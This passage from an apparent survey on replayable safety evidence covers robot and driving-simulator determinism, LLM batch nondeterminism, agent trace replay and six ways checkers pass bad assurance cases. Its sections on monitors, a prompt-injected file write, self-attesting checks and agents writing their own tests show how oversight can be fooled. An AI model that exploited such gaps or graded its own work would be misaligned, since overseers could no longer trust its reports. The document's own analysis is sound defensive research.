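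Starting a replay from the middle of the run also removes some noise. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the earlier steps fixed because a full re-run might diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures how a change to one step shifts the distribution of outcomes, and validates the method on synthetic cases with known causes.

A counterfactual has no recorded outcome for comparison, so how far to trust its result depends on the simulator. In *FlowSim* (2026), researchers edited a recorded scene so that a car that had stopped at a red light kept driving, and simulated the next 5.5 seconds. The result looked plausible, but there was no log to check it against.

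### What level may a report claim?

*Beyond Object Validation* has three levels of replayability: "none", "trace only" and "deterministic replay". With a trace, people can inspect what happened. With deterministic replay, they can also reproduce the result. Tengjiao Liu's rule is that a report may not claim a higher level than its sources. If ρ is the level, then for every source

ρ(report) ≤ ρ(source).

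An artifact's replay status can therefore be no stronger than that of its weakest source. If the robot's safety summary uses simulations that allow deterministic replay and a field test that left only a trace, the summary is "trace only".

Engineers may raise the level by adding support, such as a complete trace or a fixed set of stored inputs. They must declare this step and link the raised level to the inputs, the retained trace, the procedure version and the validator's result. If a report lists a higher level without this support, the validator issues an error and blocks it.

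Liu treats risk separately and reverses the inequality. A report must declare at least as much outside access and as many changes to stored data as its sources involved. For example, compiling a report on a local computer doesn't change the fact that a finding came from a remote database, and a perfect replay doesn't restore a file that the agent deleted.

A single replay level can still be ambiguous. If a report on the robot's field test is labelled "deterministic replay", the label might mean only that the 30 cm verdict can be recomputed from the log. The developer should therefore give the run and the verdict separate levels.

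### Six preconditions for a counterfactual replay

Counterfactual replay makes the heaviest demands on the records. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, lists six preconditions:

| Precondition | What the records must contain |
|---|---|
| Identified model | The exact model and its version |
| Recoverable decision context | The full input, the descriptions of the tools, and any relevant memory or policy |
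| Control of randomness | The seed or sampling settings, or stated limits on how much runs may vary |
| Monitor's view | What the program watching the agent could see, such as its actions, its written reasoning or both |
| Permissions and policy | What the agent was allowed to do, and under which rules |
| Environment | A specification for recreating the surroundings and the side effects of the tools |

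The monitor's view and the permissions are on the list because engineers can't change a condition that nobody recorded. Suppose an agent emailed a customer list. To find out what it would have done without permission, an investigator first needs to know whether it had permission.

In the design, each decision gets a verdict of "possible", "degraded" or "impossible", with a list of the unmet preconditions. Solozobov's definition doesn't set the boundary between the last two. A replay with a missing seed seems to be degraded, because engineers could still repeat the run many times and compare the spread of results. If they don't know which model to run, "impossible" seems right.

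"Possible" means only that the required artifacts are present. The recorded seed could be wrong, the environment specification could omit a library, or the run could come out differently for some other reason. Solozobov therefore lists executed replays separately, and the tool never labels a run "replayable". At most, it reports that the preconditions are satisfied.

Solozobov tried the released tool on four existing traces. The tool grades twelve fields as present (1), partial (0.5) or missing (0) and averages the grades to give a completeness score.

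| Trace | Completeness score | Exact model version | Notes on policy and counterfactual replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding session | 0.458 | Partial | Missing |
| Public web-research run with a grade | 0.458 | Partial | Missing |
| Log from Inspect, a testing framework, with a mock model | 0.667 | Partial | Missing |
| Synthetic example | 0.833 | Present | Partial |

The coding session had three fields present, five partial and four missing, so its score is (3 + 5 × 0.5)/12 = 0.458. Two of the three present fields didn't come from the trace. The person running the tool supplied one, and the tool wrote the other, a statement of what the score doesn't cover. Without those two fields, the score would be 3.5/10, or 0.35. The web-research run has the same score as the coding session but different gaps, so the list of gaps is more useful than the score.

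None of the four traces met the replay preconditions, and Solozobov concludes that a counterfactual replay of them isn't well defined. The test was narrower than this conclusion suggests. The released tool checks whether a trace identifies the model version, refers back to the run and includes notes on policy. It doesn't check the decision context, randomness, the monitor's view or the environment as replay preconditions. It also never grades the policy notes above "partial", so no trace could have fully met that precondition.

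The finding about model versions is more informative, because a trace could have passed that check. Only the synthetic example passed, and its author had written the version in by hand. Solozobov leaves replays to a second version of the study and nobody ran one for this version, so it is still unknown whether runs that meet all six preconditions would replay successfully.

### What counts as a match?

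Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed all 71 failed runs from an archive of agents working in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In each run, the agent had written code to carry out a task. Liu and Lu executed that code again, unchanged, in a fresh copy of AppWorld, without calling the model. They replayed each run twice under the declared settings and twice while resetting the random number generator before every step, for a total of 284 attempts.

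| What had to match both times | Declared settings (of 71) | With the generator reset (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 | 70 |
| Test result only | 70 | 70 |

Under the declared settings, the share of successful replays was 59%, 93% or 99%, depending on the comparison. One run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown. The strictest comparison rejected 25 runs in which the text of login-token expiry times differed, although at least 24 of them still ended in the right state. The loosest comparison accepted four runs that had left different data in the simulated phone. Liu and Lu recommend reporting results for several levels of comparison instead of a single "replayable" label.

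The choice also matters when the model runs again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes an agent that processed a synthetic record with a negative trade price three times. It quarantined the record every time but referred it to a person only in the first run. Someone who compared only the decisions would call the three runs identical, but two of them would contradict an assurance case that claimed a person sees every such record.

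### A diagnosis that others can recompute

After an incident, investigators may want to replay the diagnosis without running the agent again. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTriage*, call a diagnosis replayable when a third party can recompute it from the recorded events and check every claim, without trusting the analyst or running a language model. This requires a closed set of inputs, a calculation that always gives the same result, claims that cite recorded events, and an explicit refusal to conclude when required evidence is missing. They write the diagnosis as

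D = C(τ, v, π),

where τ is the recorded trace, v is the version of the software that translates its events into a common format, and π is the policy, fixed before the run.

In one example, an untrusted request tells an agent to write to a protected file. The agent's closing message can't establish whether the file was written. The trace contains the call to the file-writing tool and a result with the same identifier, which shows the write finished. AgentTriage cites these events and classifies the attack as successful. Without the result, it wouldn't have counted the write as completed.

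Ying and colleagues acknowledge that AgentTriage can't show that the record is complete. If the agent wrote a second file by a route that nobody had set up to record, that event would never enter τ. The trace could still look complete, and every replay would give the same diagnosis, which would leave out the second file.

A replayable diagnosis can also be wrong. The team tested AgentTriage on 120 cases from five agent frameworks, using its own scenarios and harmless synthetic files. Two annotators worked out the correct answers without seeing AgentTriage's, and a third settled their disagreements. AgentTriage got every required part right, including the evidence, in 103 cases, and replaying the other 17 would reproduce the same mistakes.

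*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), a protocol for authorising agents' actions, sensibly requires a checker to report missing evidence as incomplete and never treat it as proof that nothing happened. It also separates a public check of the evidence's integrity from full replay, which requires privileged access. A hospital could likewise let outsiders check the hashes and reserve replay of patient data for authorised investigators.

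### 7,500 matching actions

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes changes to cloud computers, and a separate control program checks each proposal against a policy before carrying it out. In a test on simulated operations, with 7,500 routine proposals and 2,500 unsafe ones, the control program rejected all the unsafe proposals. A replay script then used the records to reconstruct the 7,500 actions that the system had carried out, and every one matched.

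Each record has the form

Cₜ = ⟨iₜ, Jₜ, Eₜ, aₜ, H(cₜ), H(Cₜ₋₁)⟩.

Each record contains the agent's proposal i, its justification J, the control program's verdict E, the executed action a, a hash of the context c and a hash of the previous record. Because the executed action is already in the record, a script could score 100% by copying it.

A harder test would hide the action and the verdict and recompute both from the proposal, the context and the policy. The script would need a separate copy of the context, because the record contains only a hash of it, which can't be reversed. He and Yu don't describe their script in enough detail to show which test it performed.

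Even the harder test would check only the records. If the policy mistakenly allowed an agent to delete a live database, the replay would apply the same policy, approve the same deletion and report a match. He and Yu had also classed all 7,500 proposals as benign before the test, so there was no harmful action for the replay to find. The match in their test is evidence that the records preserved what the system did. The 2,500 rejections are more relevant to safety, although He and Yu generated those unsafe proposals themselves.

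### The robot's replay-status entry

Suppose the hospital robot's developer has now rerun the 1,000 simulations on build c41e and found the missing field-test log. The entry might look like this:

| Item | Simulated encounters | Field test |
|---|---|---|
| Build | c41e | c41e |
| Material kept | Logs, seeds, settings, and copies of the simulator and the robot's software | Speed, time at rest and gap for each stop |
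| Record replay of the 30 cm rule | Done: all 1,000 verdicts match | Done: all verdicts match |
| Record replay of the 1.5-second rule | Done: all 1,000 verdicts match | Undecidable: no detection times |
| System re-run | Done for 50 runs chosen at random: all 50 match | Impossible to repeat exactly |
| What the re-runs compared | Verdict, and final position to within 1 cm | – |
| Counterfactual replay | Possible, not done | Impossible from this log |
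| Level of the run | Deterministic replay, tested on 50 runs | Trace only |

The entry gives the number of re-runs because 50 matches don't guarantee that all 1,000 runs would match. If 50 of the 1,000 runs wouldn't reproduce, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 7% of the time. Simulations take fairly little compute, so the developer might as well re-run them all.

The field test is harder to improve. The engineers could rebuild the corridor in the simulator and vary the robot's speed there, but those results would belong in the simulation column. For the next field test, they can at least record detection times and raw sensor data. A program could then feed the same sensor data to the robot's person detector and check whether it raises the warning at the same moment.

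The developer also has to keep the entry up to date. The re-runs on c41e become stale once engineers install the next build. If somebody then deletes the copies of c41e and its simulator, those runs can't be repeated, and their level drops to "trace only".

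## Why can a re-run give a different result?

The hospital robot's developer re-ran 50 simulated encounters, and all 50 matched the originals. Many robots and simulators would fail that test. Even with the same software, settings and seed, a re-run can give a different result because a message arrived late, a graphics chip added numbers in a different order, or a tyre wore down. Engineers call a system deterministic if the same inputs always give the same result.

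### The order of messages

Robot software usually consists of many small programs that exchange messages. In ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, the order in which they run depends on when messages arrive and how long each calculation takes. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a detector looks for objects in camera images and a planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds, using the latest detection. In one run the detector's timing changes slightly, so the planner uses the detection from image 2 instead of image 3. If the older detection leads to a fault, an engineer who repeats the test may not see it again.

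In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by running a program 100 times on each of several processors. The program estimates a vehicle's position from recorded laser scans. Under ordinary ROS 2, one desktop processor gave the same result every time, two server processors gave varying results, and a small ARM processor fell so far behind that the estimate failed. The team then ran all the programs in one process, in a fixed order, and advanced the simulated clock only when each had finished. With these changes, every run on every processor gave the same result. A second test, designed to be sensitive to order, gave identical results in 600 runs on six processors.

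But on a real robot, time keeps passing during calculations. The ARM processor was too slow for the job, and the fixed order hid this. Sagmeister and colleagues let engineers add artificial delays to represent calculation time. They intend the method for research and testing, not for deployed robots. Huang and colleagues instead have every component read its inputs and write its outputs at preset times. With either method, the developer should record the order or timing rules, the assumed delays and the processor. For a run on the real robot, the log needs to show when each program received each message.

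### Physics and game engines

Many driving simulators run on game engines, which calculate movement and draw the scene. Games need to look smooth, so an engine may let the length of each physics step depend on how long the last frame took to draw. The same car can then follow a slightly different path when the computer is busy.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, tested CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with the physics step fixed at 0.05 seconds. They ran six situations at a T-junction 1,000 times each. The cars and pedestrians followed preset routes, and other programs kept the computer busy to varying degrees. The team calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position at each moment and reported the largest:

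| Road users | Collision? | Largest deviation | Largest deviation before any collision, at up to 75% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | No | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars | Yes | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian | No | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian | Yes | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians | Either | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Chance and colleagues suggest ending each test at the first collision. That is reasonable if the claim is that the robot avoids contact, but a claim about injuries also depends on what happens after the collision.

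Small differences in position can change a verdict. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random tests ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving software, with 1,000 tests in four of them and 100 in the slowest. For the worst-affected requirement in each combination, the share of flaky tests was 1% on an empty single-lane road; 6%, 16% and 40% for three driving systems in the CARLA simulator; and 74% for the built-in driver in the BeamNG simulator. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 tests with varying results, and only one test showed something physically impossible, a street that disappeared. The other variations might have revealed real faults, so discarding flaky tests would be a mistake.

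*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) reports that the number of safety violations varied over ten runs in 40 of 128 CARLA scenarios. At one junction, the same car passed safely in some runs and got stuck or hit another car in others. In the scenario with the most varied results, the car appeared to do the same thing every time, driving straight through a street barrier because of a bug, but the collision sensor reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. In MetaDrive, another simulator, none of 200 scenarios varied, but those scenes were simpler and used different driving software.

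These studies used old versions of CARLA, and Osikowicz and colleagues note that a later release is supposed to be more deterministic. But *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) still reports that a fixed seed doesn't reproduce a run in its CARLA tests, so it treats each run as a separate random draw.

Simulators that run many copies of a robot at once on a graphics chip add another source of variation. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such simulators with a real laboratory experiment in which a ball rolled into a stack of 27 cubes. Results varied between runs, and between copies within a run, even from identical starting conditions. The most realistic simulator, ManiSkill, placed the cubes an average of 2.52 cm from their measured positions, with a reported spread of zero, so a repeatable result can still be inaccurate.

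Simulated images can vary between runs, as well as movement. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce a robot-control model's published scores using the official model files and seeds. On three tasks, the reproduced scores differed from the published ones by more than 27%, and the researchers suspect that small changes in lighting and shadows were the cause. For any simulated run, the developer should fix the simulator version, physics step, seeds and number of simulations running at once, and record how busy the computer was.

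### Adding numbers in a different order

Computers round most results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

Graphics chips split long sums among many small processors, and the order in which they combine the parts can change from run to run, which can change the rounding error. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding alone doesn't make results vary, because the same order always gives the same error.

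*VLG-Drive* (2026), which describes a driving system, reports that this kind of variation shifts the car's first planned path by a few centimetres. The shift grows because the path determines what the cameras see next. This weakens Osikowicz and colleagues' conclusion that the simulator caused all their flaky tests. They reasoned that the driving model's weights were frozen, but a frozen model can still give slightly different outputs on a graphics chip. Control software can also cause variation. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 repeats of one simulation differed even without simulated sensor noise, partly because of the program that calculated the car's control commands.

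The developer should record the processor model, drivers, compiler and numerical libraries, and turn on deterministic routines where they exist. Logging the person detector's raw output for each image also helps, because if two runs end differently, an engineer can find the first image on which the outputs differed.

### Batching and sampling in language models

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and usually picks among the likely ones at random. A seed fixes the random choice, and setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always take the most probable token. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these two settings are not enough to reproduce an answer, though people commonly assume they are.

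A re-run can give a different result because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that the usual explanation, rounding combined with parallel processing, was incomplete because it left out this effect. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch while the answer still depends on which batch a request lands in. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in probability can swap them, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

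The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they got 1,000 identical outputs from the model Qwen3-8B, but that the first version cut the server's throughput by about 61.5%. The widely used server programs vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the approach, and other researchers have looked for methods that reduce throughput less. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates text quickly, checks it against a reproducible calculation and redoes the parts that differ. In *BlockLock* (2026), the server keeps the size and shape of every batch fixed, which allows it to use the standard routines. Identical output is guaranteed only while those dimensions stay the same, so the developer has to record them.

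A developer who controls the server can therefore now reproduce a language model's text exactly, though this slows generation. The record should include the model's hash, the full input, the seed and temperature, the chip, and the server software with its batch settings. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that nobody had evaluated an equivalent remedy for image generators.

When the developer doesn't control the server, runs of longer tasks have more chances to diverge. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that tests the screens in cars. Its developers ran six scenarios five times each. Tasks of one to three steps had the same outcome every time they were run, while those with more than seven steps were less stable. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error. Runs that reached a verdict on the same scenario always agreed, so a checker that ignored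 unfinished runs would have reported perfect consistency.

### Services and hardware that have changed

Hosted models, online maps and online databases can change between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* mentions a method of comparing outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise model. The method relies on deterministic output, because otherwise normal variation could look like a switch. Besides keeping the responses for replay, the developer can record the provider's version number and send the same test questions at regular intervals. This may reveal that the service has changed, but it doesn't restore the earlier version.

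No one can restore a robot's worn tyres to their condition on the day of a test. The developer should record sensor calibrations, replaced parts, operating hours and battery condition, and measure the robot's braking before and after each field test. If a re-run then gives a longer stopping distance, engineers can tell whether the brakes or the software are the likely cause.

### When recorded people do not react

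In log replay, recorded people and vehicles can't react to the tested system, so the replay becomes less realistic as the new run departs from the recording.

Suppose that in the original recording the robot is 4 metres from a doorway and moving at 1.0 metre per second. A nurse in the doorway sees it coming, waits for it to pass after four seconds, and steps out at five seconds. The developer then installs more cautious software that approaches doorways at 0.8 metres per second:

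| Time | Robot in the recording | Robot with new software | Recorded nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 m before the doorway | 4 m before | Waits |
| 2 s | 2 m before | 2.4 m before | Waits |
| 4 s | At the doorway | 0.8 m before | Waits |
| 5 s | 1 m past | At the doorway | Steps out |

The replay ends in a collision, so the more cautious software fails. A real nurse would probably have waited another second, but the nurse in the replay can't react to what the software does.

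Log replay can also hide a fault. Suppose that in another recording the old software sounded a horn and a porter jumped aside. Even if the new software never sounds the horn, the recorded porter still jumps aside, so the robot passes the test.

*AETHER* measured the first problem by testing four driving programs with recorded traffic and with simulated traffic that could react. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that weren't the tested car's fault fell from 195 to 9 when the other vehicles could react. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the crashes caused by recorded vehicles were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. A modest change in speed, like the robot's, can be enough to cause such a crash.

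Reactive traffic also has a weakness, because it relies on a model of how people react. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defends log replay for testing because errors in such a model would affect the tested system's score. Results in *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) support this concern. Traffic models that closely matched the recordings had many more collisions once the tested car left its recorded path, though still fewer than log replay. *AETHER*'s developers haven't tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic.

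A checker can at least measure how far the paths have diverged. The new robot is 0.4 metres behind the recorded one after two seconds and 1 metre behind after five. The developer could set a limit in advance, perhaps 0.3 metres when a person is nearby, and have the checker report "undecidable" for anything that happens once the gap exceeds it. The limit should also cover signals such as the horn, since the robots' positions don't differ in the porter's case.

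### Which differences should a checker accept?

Suppose the original robot stopped 30.4 cm from a person, just meeting the 30 cm rule. Three re-runs show how the choice of comparison affects the result:

| Re-run | Gap | Exact match? | Within 1 cm? | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.4 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 29.8 cm | No | Yes | No |
| C | 62.0 cm | No | No | Yes |

Comparing hashes is an easy way to check for an exact match, but it rejects runs that differ only in a time stamp. Exact matches can also create too much confidence. If engineers force the robot's programs to run in one fixed order, 1,000 identical runs of an encounter provide no more evidence than one, and the real robot may use a different order. Identical outputs may also have different causes. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving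 Perception*, used three perception models to compare real street images with synthetic versions from ten image generators. Agreement between the outputs was at best a weak guide to whether a model had relied on the same parts of both images. For example, a steering model could choose the right angle because of something odd in the synthetic sky.

Chance and colleagues chose a tolerance of 1 cm to allow for harmless differences. A tolerance of 1 metre couldn't distinguish a collision from a near miss, and a tiny one would flag trivial rounding errors. Re-run B shows that even 1 cm is too loose when the original result is close to the limit, so the checker should compare verdicts as well as positions.

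The statistic matters too. In an early test by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. They avoided averages, which would have hidden such cases, and used the largest standard deviation instead. But a standard deviation across runs can also hide a rare error. If one of n runs is off by a distance d and the rest are identical, the standard deviation is

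σ = d√(n − 1)/n.

With 1,000 runs and one error of 30 cm, the standard deviation is 0.95 cm, which is within the 1 cm tolerance even though the robot may have hit someone. Reporting the largest difference between any two runs is safer.

When individual runs can't match, the checker can compare the distribution of results over many runs. Bulat and colleagues group repeated runs of each scenario and calculate how uncertain the result is. Grouping by scenario is important because the robot can have a new fault even when the overall failure rate is unchanged. For example, the old software might fail five tests with wheelchairs, while the new software fails five with standing adults.

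The number of runs also limits what a comparison can detect. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes at least 25 hours at five minutes per run. Ten runs should reveal common variations, but they have about a 97% chance of missing a variation that occurs in three of every 1,000 runs.

### Separate checks for simulation and hardware

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for replay in self-driving laboratories, where software plans experiments, robots and instruments carry them out, and the measurements guide the next step. It distinguishes three kinds of replay. A dry run checks only the format and safety of the commands. A simulated replay sends the commands to a software model of the laboratory. A hardware replay uses the real equipment, but only for operations on an approved list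 and with a person's permission.

Their release checklist requires records of code and model versions, device calibrations, clock offsets, random seeds, sampling temperature and batch size. It also calls for a dry run, a simulated replay and, when the devices are available, a hardware replay. A report on a dry run or simulated replay has to name the hardware conditions that the replay didn't test. If someone can't reconstruct an experiment from its records, it gets a separate "replay" failure label, even if the physical work succeeded.

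The team also uses different rules for replaying a record and repeating an experiment. A replay must reproduce the order of events and recalculate the measurements to within fixed tolerances. Independent repeats must meet an equivalence margin, the largest difference that the researchers agreed in advance to ignore. Suppose the hospital robot's average stopping gap is 1 cm larger in new field tests, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 cm smaller to 6 cm larger. The difference isn't statistically significant, but if the margin is 3 cm either way, the developer can't call the results equivalent because the interval extends beyond it. More tests might settle the question.

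The checklist is still a proposal, and its developers haven't yet validated replay from start to finish. Recording one batch size won't be enough if the laboratory uses a shared language model whose batches keep changing. But separating the simulated check from the hardware check would suit the hospital robot well. The simulated check could require a re-run to reproduce the verdict for every encounter and the robot's position to within 1 cm, and list tyre wear, floor condition and sensor ageing as untested. The hardware check could measure braking on the hospital's own floor, using a padded dummy in place of the nurse.

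## How can a checker pass a bad case?

The hospital robot's simulated and hardware checks could both pass even though its assurance case is bad. A checker applies only the rules that people gave it, to records that people or programs may have got wrong. A wrong pass can arise in six ways:

| Cause | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The list omits something the case needs, so the checker never looks for it |
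| Test that can't fail | The test gives the same answer whatever the evidence |
| Self-supplied evidence | The party under judgement provides the value that the checker relies on |
| Shared error | The program that generated the evidence and the checker make the same mistake |
| Damaged or forged records | The records don't match what happened |
| Faulty checker | The checker has a bug, or later steps ignore its verdict |

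### Missing requirements

A checker can pass a bad case when a rule is missing, and its output does not show the omission. The contradictory July 2026 release passed because no rule compared the score in the report with the one in the certificate.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) classifies 225 faults that a checker missed. The researchers had introduced small faults into a toy set of software tools, and these 225 changed the tools' behaviour without being caught. No rule covered 119 of them. A rule covered another 86, but the checker never put the tool into a state that would reveal the fault. The last 20 crashed the checker. The checker ran only one simple kind of rule, so the total is weak evidence of how many faults a full set of rules would miss, but the breakdown shows that besides writing a rule, someone has to supply inputs that exercise it.

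A checker that only compares the number of requirements with the number of supporting entries can pass a case after someone deletes a requirement and its entry together. One defence is to rebuild the list of requirements from its source. Zhang's method takes the required jobs from a workflow file, and a second program, written in another language, works out the list again from the same file. The second program rejected all 180 lists that Zhang had tampered with.

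Rebuilding the list doesn't help if the workflow file is the wrong version or the claim covers too little. If the robot's developer dropped people in wheelchairs from the claim, the rebuilt list would leave them out too.

### Tests that cannot fail

Suppose a rule requires the robot to leave at least 30 cm at every stop s in its log L:

∀ s ∈ L, gap(s) ≥ 30 cm.

In logic, a statement about every member of an empty list is true. If the robot's logging program crashes before the first stop, the list of recorded stops, L, is empty and the robot passes. The developer can prevent this by also requiring L to contain as many stops as the test plan specified.

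A check can pass because the thing it should examine is absent, a fault that Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call vacuity in *Bounded Loops*. They found 47 such checks in their own catalogue of software for supervising AI agents, all in code that had shipped and passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched for citations using patterns built from a list of known law reports, so it never examined invented citations to reports outside that list.

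A comparison also cannot fail if both values come from the same source. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined software that prepares records of agents' runs for a language model to judge. One of the software's checkers loaded a file's text, calculated a hash from it, and compared that with a second hash of the same loaded text. The two would match even if someone had already changed the file. The checker should have compared the file's hash with the one that an earlier program had stored in the manifest.

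### Evidence supplied by the party under judgement

A strict test is useless if the party being tested chooses the value it checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation, and a late audit of their own software found three instances of it. In one, the software recorded which check had run by relying on what the check itself reported. Checking that the evidence exists doesn't catch this problem, because none of the evidence is missing. The checker needs a value that the party being tested can't control.

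A checker can easily pass a bad case if it relies on stored verdicts. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing agents when information changes during a task, such as an insurance limit changing while an agent processes a claim. One of the framework's tools replayed 28 archived runs but kept the archive's verdicts on whether each run was valid and whether the agent had succeeded. It accepted all ten valid records and rejected none of the 18 corrupted ones. A separate program that recalculated the agent's success gave the expected answers for all 28.

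Coding agents often write both a program and its tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes that such tests should never count as evidence on their own. If the agent misreads the specification, the program and the tests can agree and both be wrong. Even an agent that reads it correctly will test only the situations it considered.

### Errors that the generator and the checker share

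Suppose the robot's distance sensor sits 10 cm behind its front bumper, and the logging program measures the gap from the sensor. The checker recalculates the gap from the raw reading, but its programmer also forgot about the bumper. At one stop both programs get 35 cm, which satisfies the 30 cm rule, although the bumper is only 25 cm from the person. Repeating the calculation won't expose the error, but measuring the distance from the bumper to the person with a tape measure will.

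The usual defence is to have someone else write a second checker. If two checkers each miss 5% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% of faults (0.05 × 0.05), but if they miss the same faults, the figure stays at 5%. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs.

Xia and colleagues found a small example of two checkers missing the same bad case. Both checkers came from the same written plan, but the writer of the second had not read the code that contained the first. The team broke the plan's requirements in 34 cases visible to both checkers. The first checker accepted two of these, and the second accepted one of the same two. If the misses were unrelated, the expected number of shared ones would be 34 × (2/34) × (1/34), or about 0.06. The counts are too small to give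 a reliable rate, but the cause of the shared miss is clear. The plan required agents' tool calls and results to match one to one, but both programs checked only that every call had a result, not that every result had a call.

Two checkers can also share a component, such as a unit-conversion library. *Testing and Verification of Quantum Compilers through Assurance Contracts and Evidence* (2026) points out that two checkers don't corroborate each other if both rely on the same faulty conversion of the input.

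Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small software services. A language model working in a fresh session, without access to the builder's conversation or tests, caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, though it occasionally rejected correct behaviour. Using a model from another company didn't increase the number caught. For work by language models, then, hiding the builder's reasoning from the second checker seems to matter more than using another company's model, but three services are a narrow basis for a general rule.

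### Damaged records

Records can lose information without anyone tampering with them. In the software that Xia and colleagues studied, the program that converted agents' runs into text left out every tool call. As a result, 53 of the 60 steps to be judged appeared blank, although every text file matched its recorded hash. One language model declined to judge the blank steps. Four others often judged them anyway, and flagged between 7 and 22 of the 27 that the benchmark had labelled correct. A checker built on a language model may therefore return a confident answer about evidence it never received.

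*Adversarial Evidence-Plane Robustness for Bounded Agent Assurance* (2026), posted in September, tested damage more systematically. The researchers started with three sets of records for which they knew the truth and applied 14 kinds of damage to each, which gave 42 cases. For each case they evaluated claims about three matters: whether the agent had deviated from what it should do, what path of actions it had taken, and where the controls had contained it. They compared each of the 126 judgements with the strongest conclusion that the surviving evidence could safely support:

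| Subject of the claim | Judgements | Established something the evidence didn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a deviation occurred | 42 | 3 |
| The path of actions | 42 | 19 |
| Where the controls contained the agent | 42 | 1 |
| Total | 126 | 23 (18.3%) |

Of the other judgements, 56 were exactly right and 47 were safely cautious, meaning that they concluded less than the evidence allowed.

The researchers had set a target of zero unsupported conclusions. Two of the 23 may be artefacts of the scoring, but the other 21 still miss the target. The failures about action paths happened mainly because damage to one part of the evidence made all of it ineligible.

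Rejecting evidence can lead to an unsupported conclusion. Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it and emails it, and only the record of the edit is damaged. The surviving records still show that the agent read the file and sent the email, so they contradict the cautious-sounding conclusion that none of the agent's actions can be established. If this happened in the study, many of the 23 judgements went wrong by dismissing good evidence, not by trusting bad evidence. A checker could avoid this error by giving each step its own status and marking only the edit as unknown.

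The researchers chose the kinds of damage and applied each one equally often, so the 18.3% isn't an estimate of how often such errors occur in practice.

### Three tools and fifteen corrupted records

Kadu and colleagues compared three ways of checking archived insurance runs. The first was their main pipeline, which they had frozen before the test. The second was a simple log checker that they had repaired after earlier misses. The third reconstructed each run in more detail and combined both kinds of check. They built 24 new cases, nine valid and 15 corrupted, and fixed the expected verdicts before running the tools once. All three tools accepted the valid records, but they missed different corruptions:

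| Corruption | Records | Missed by frozen pipeline | Missed by repaired checker | Missed by reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps missing from the run | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pages showing the old value after it had changed | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate approval | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Required information never reached the agent | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Approval before the change | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

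The pipeline's misses came from rules that were slightly too narrow. Its test for completeness examined only the steps still on the list, so it couldn't detect that others had been removed. Another rule required at least one approval request when it should have required exactly one. Running the pipeline and the repaired checker together would have caught all 15 records.

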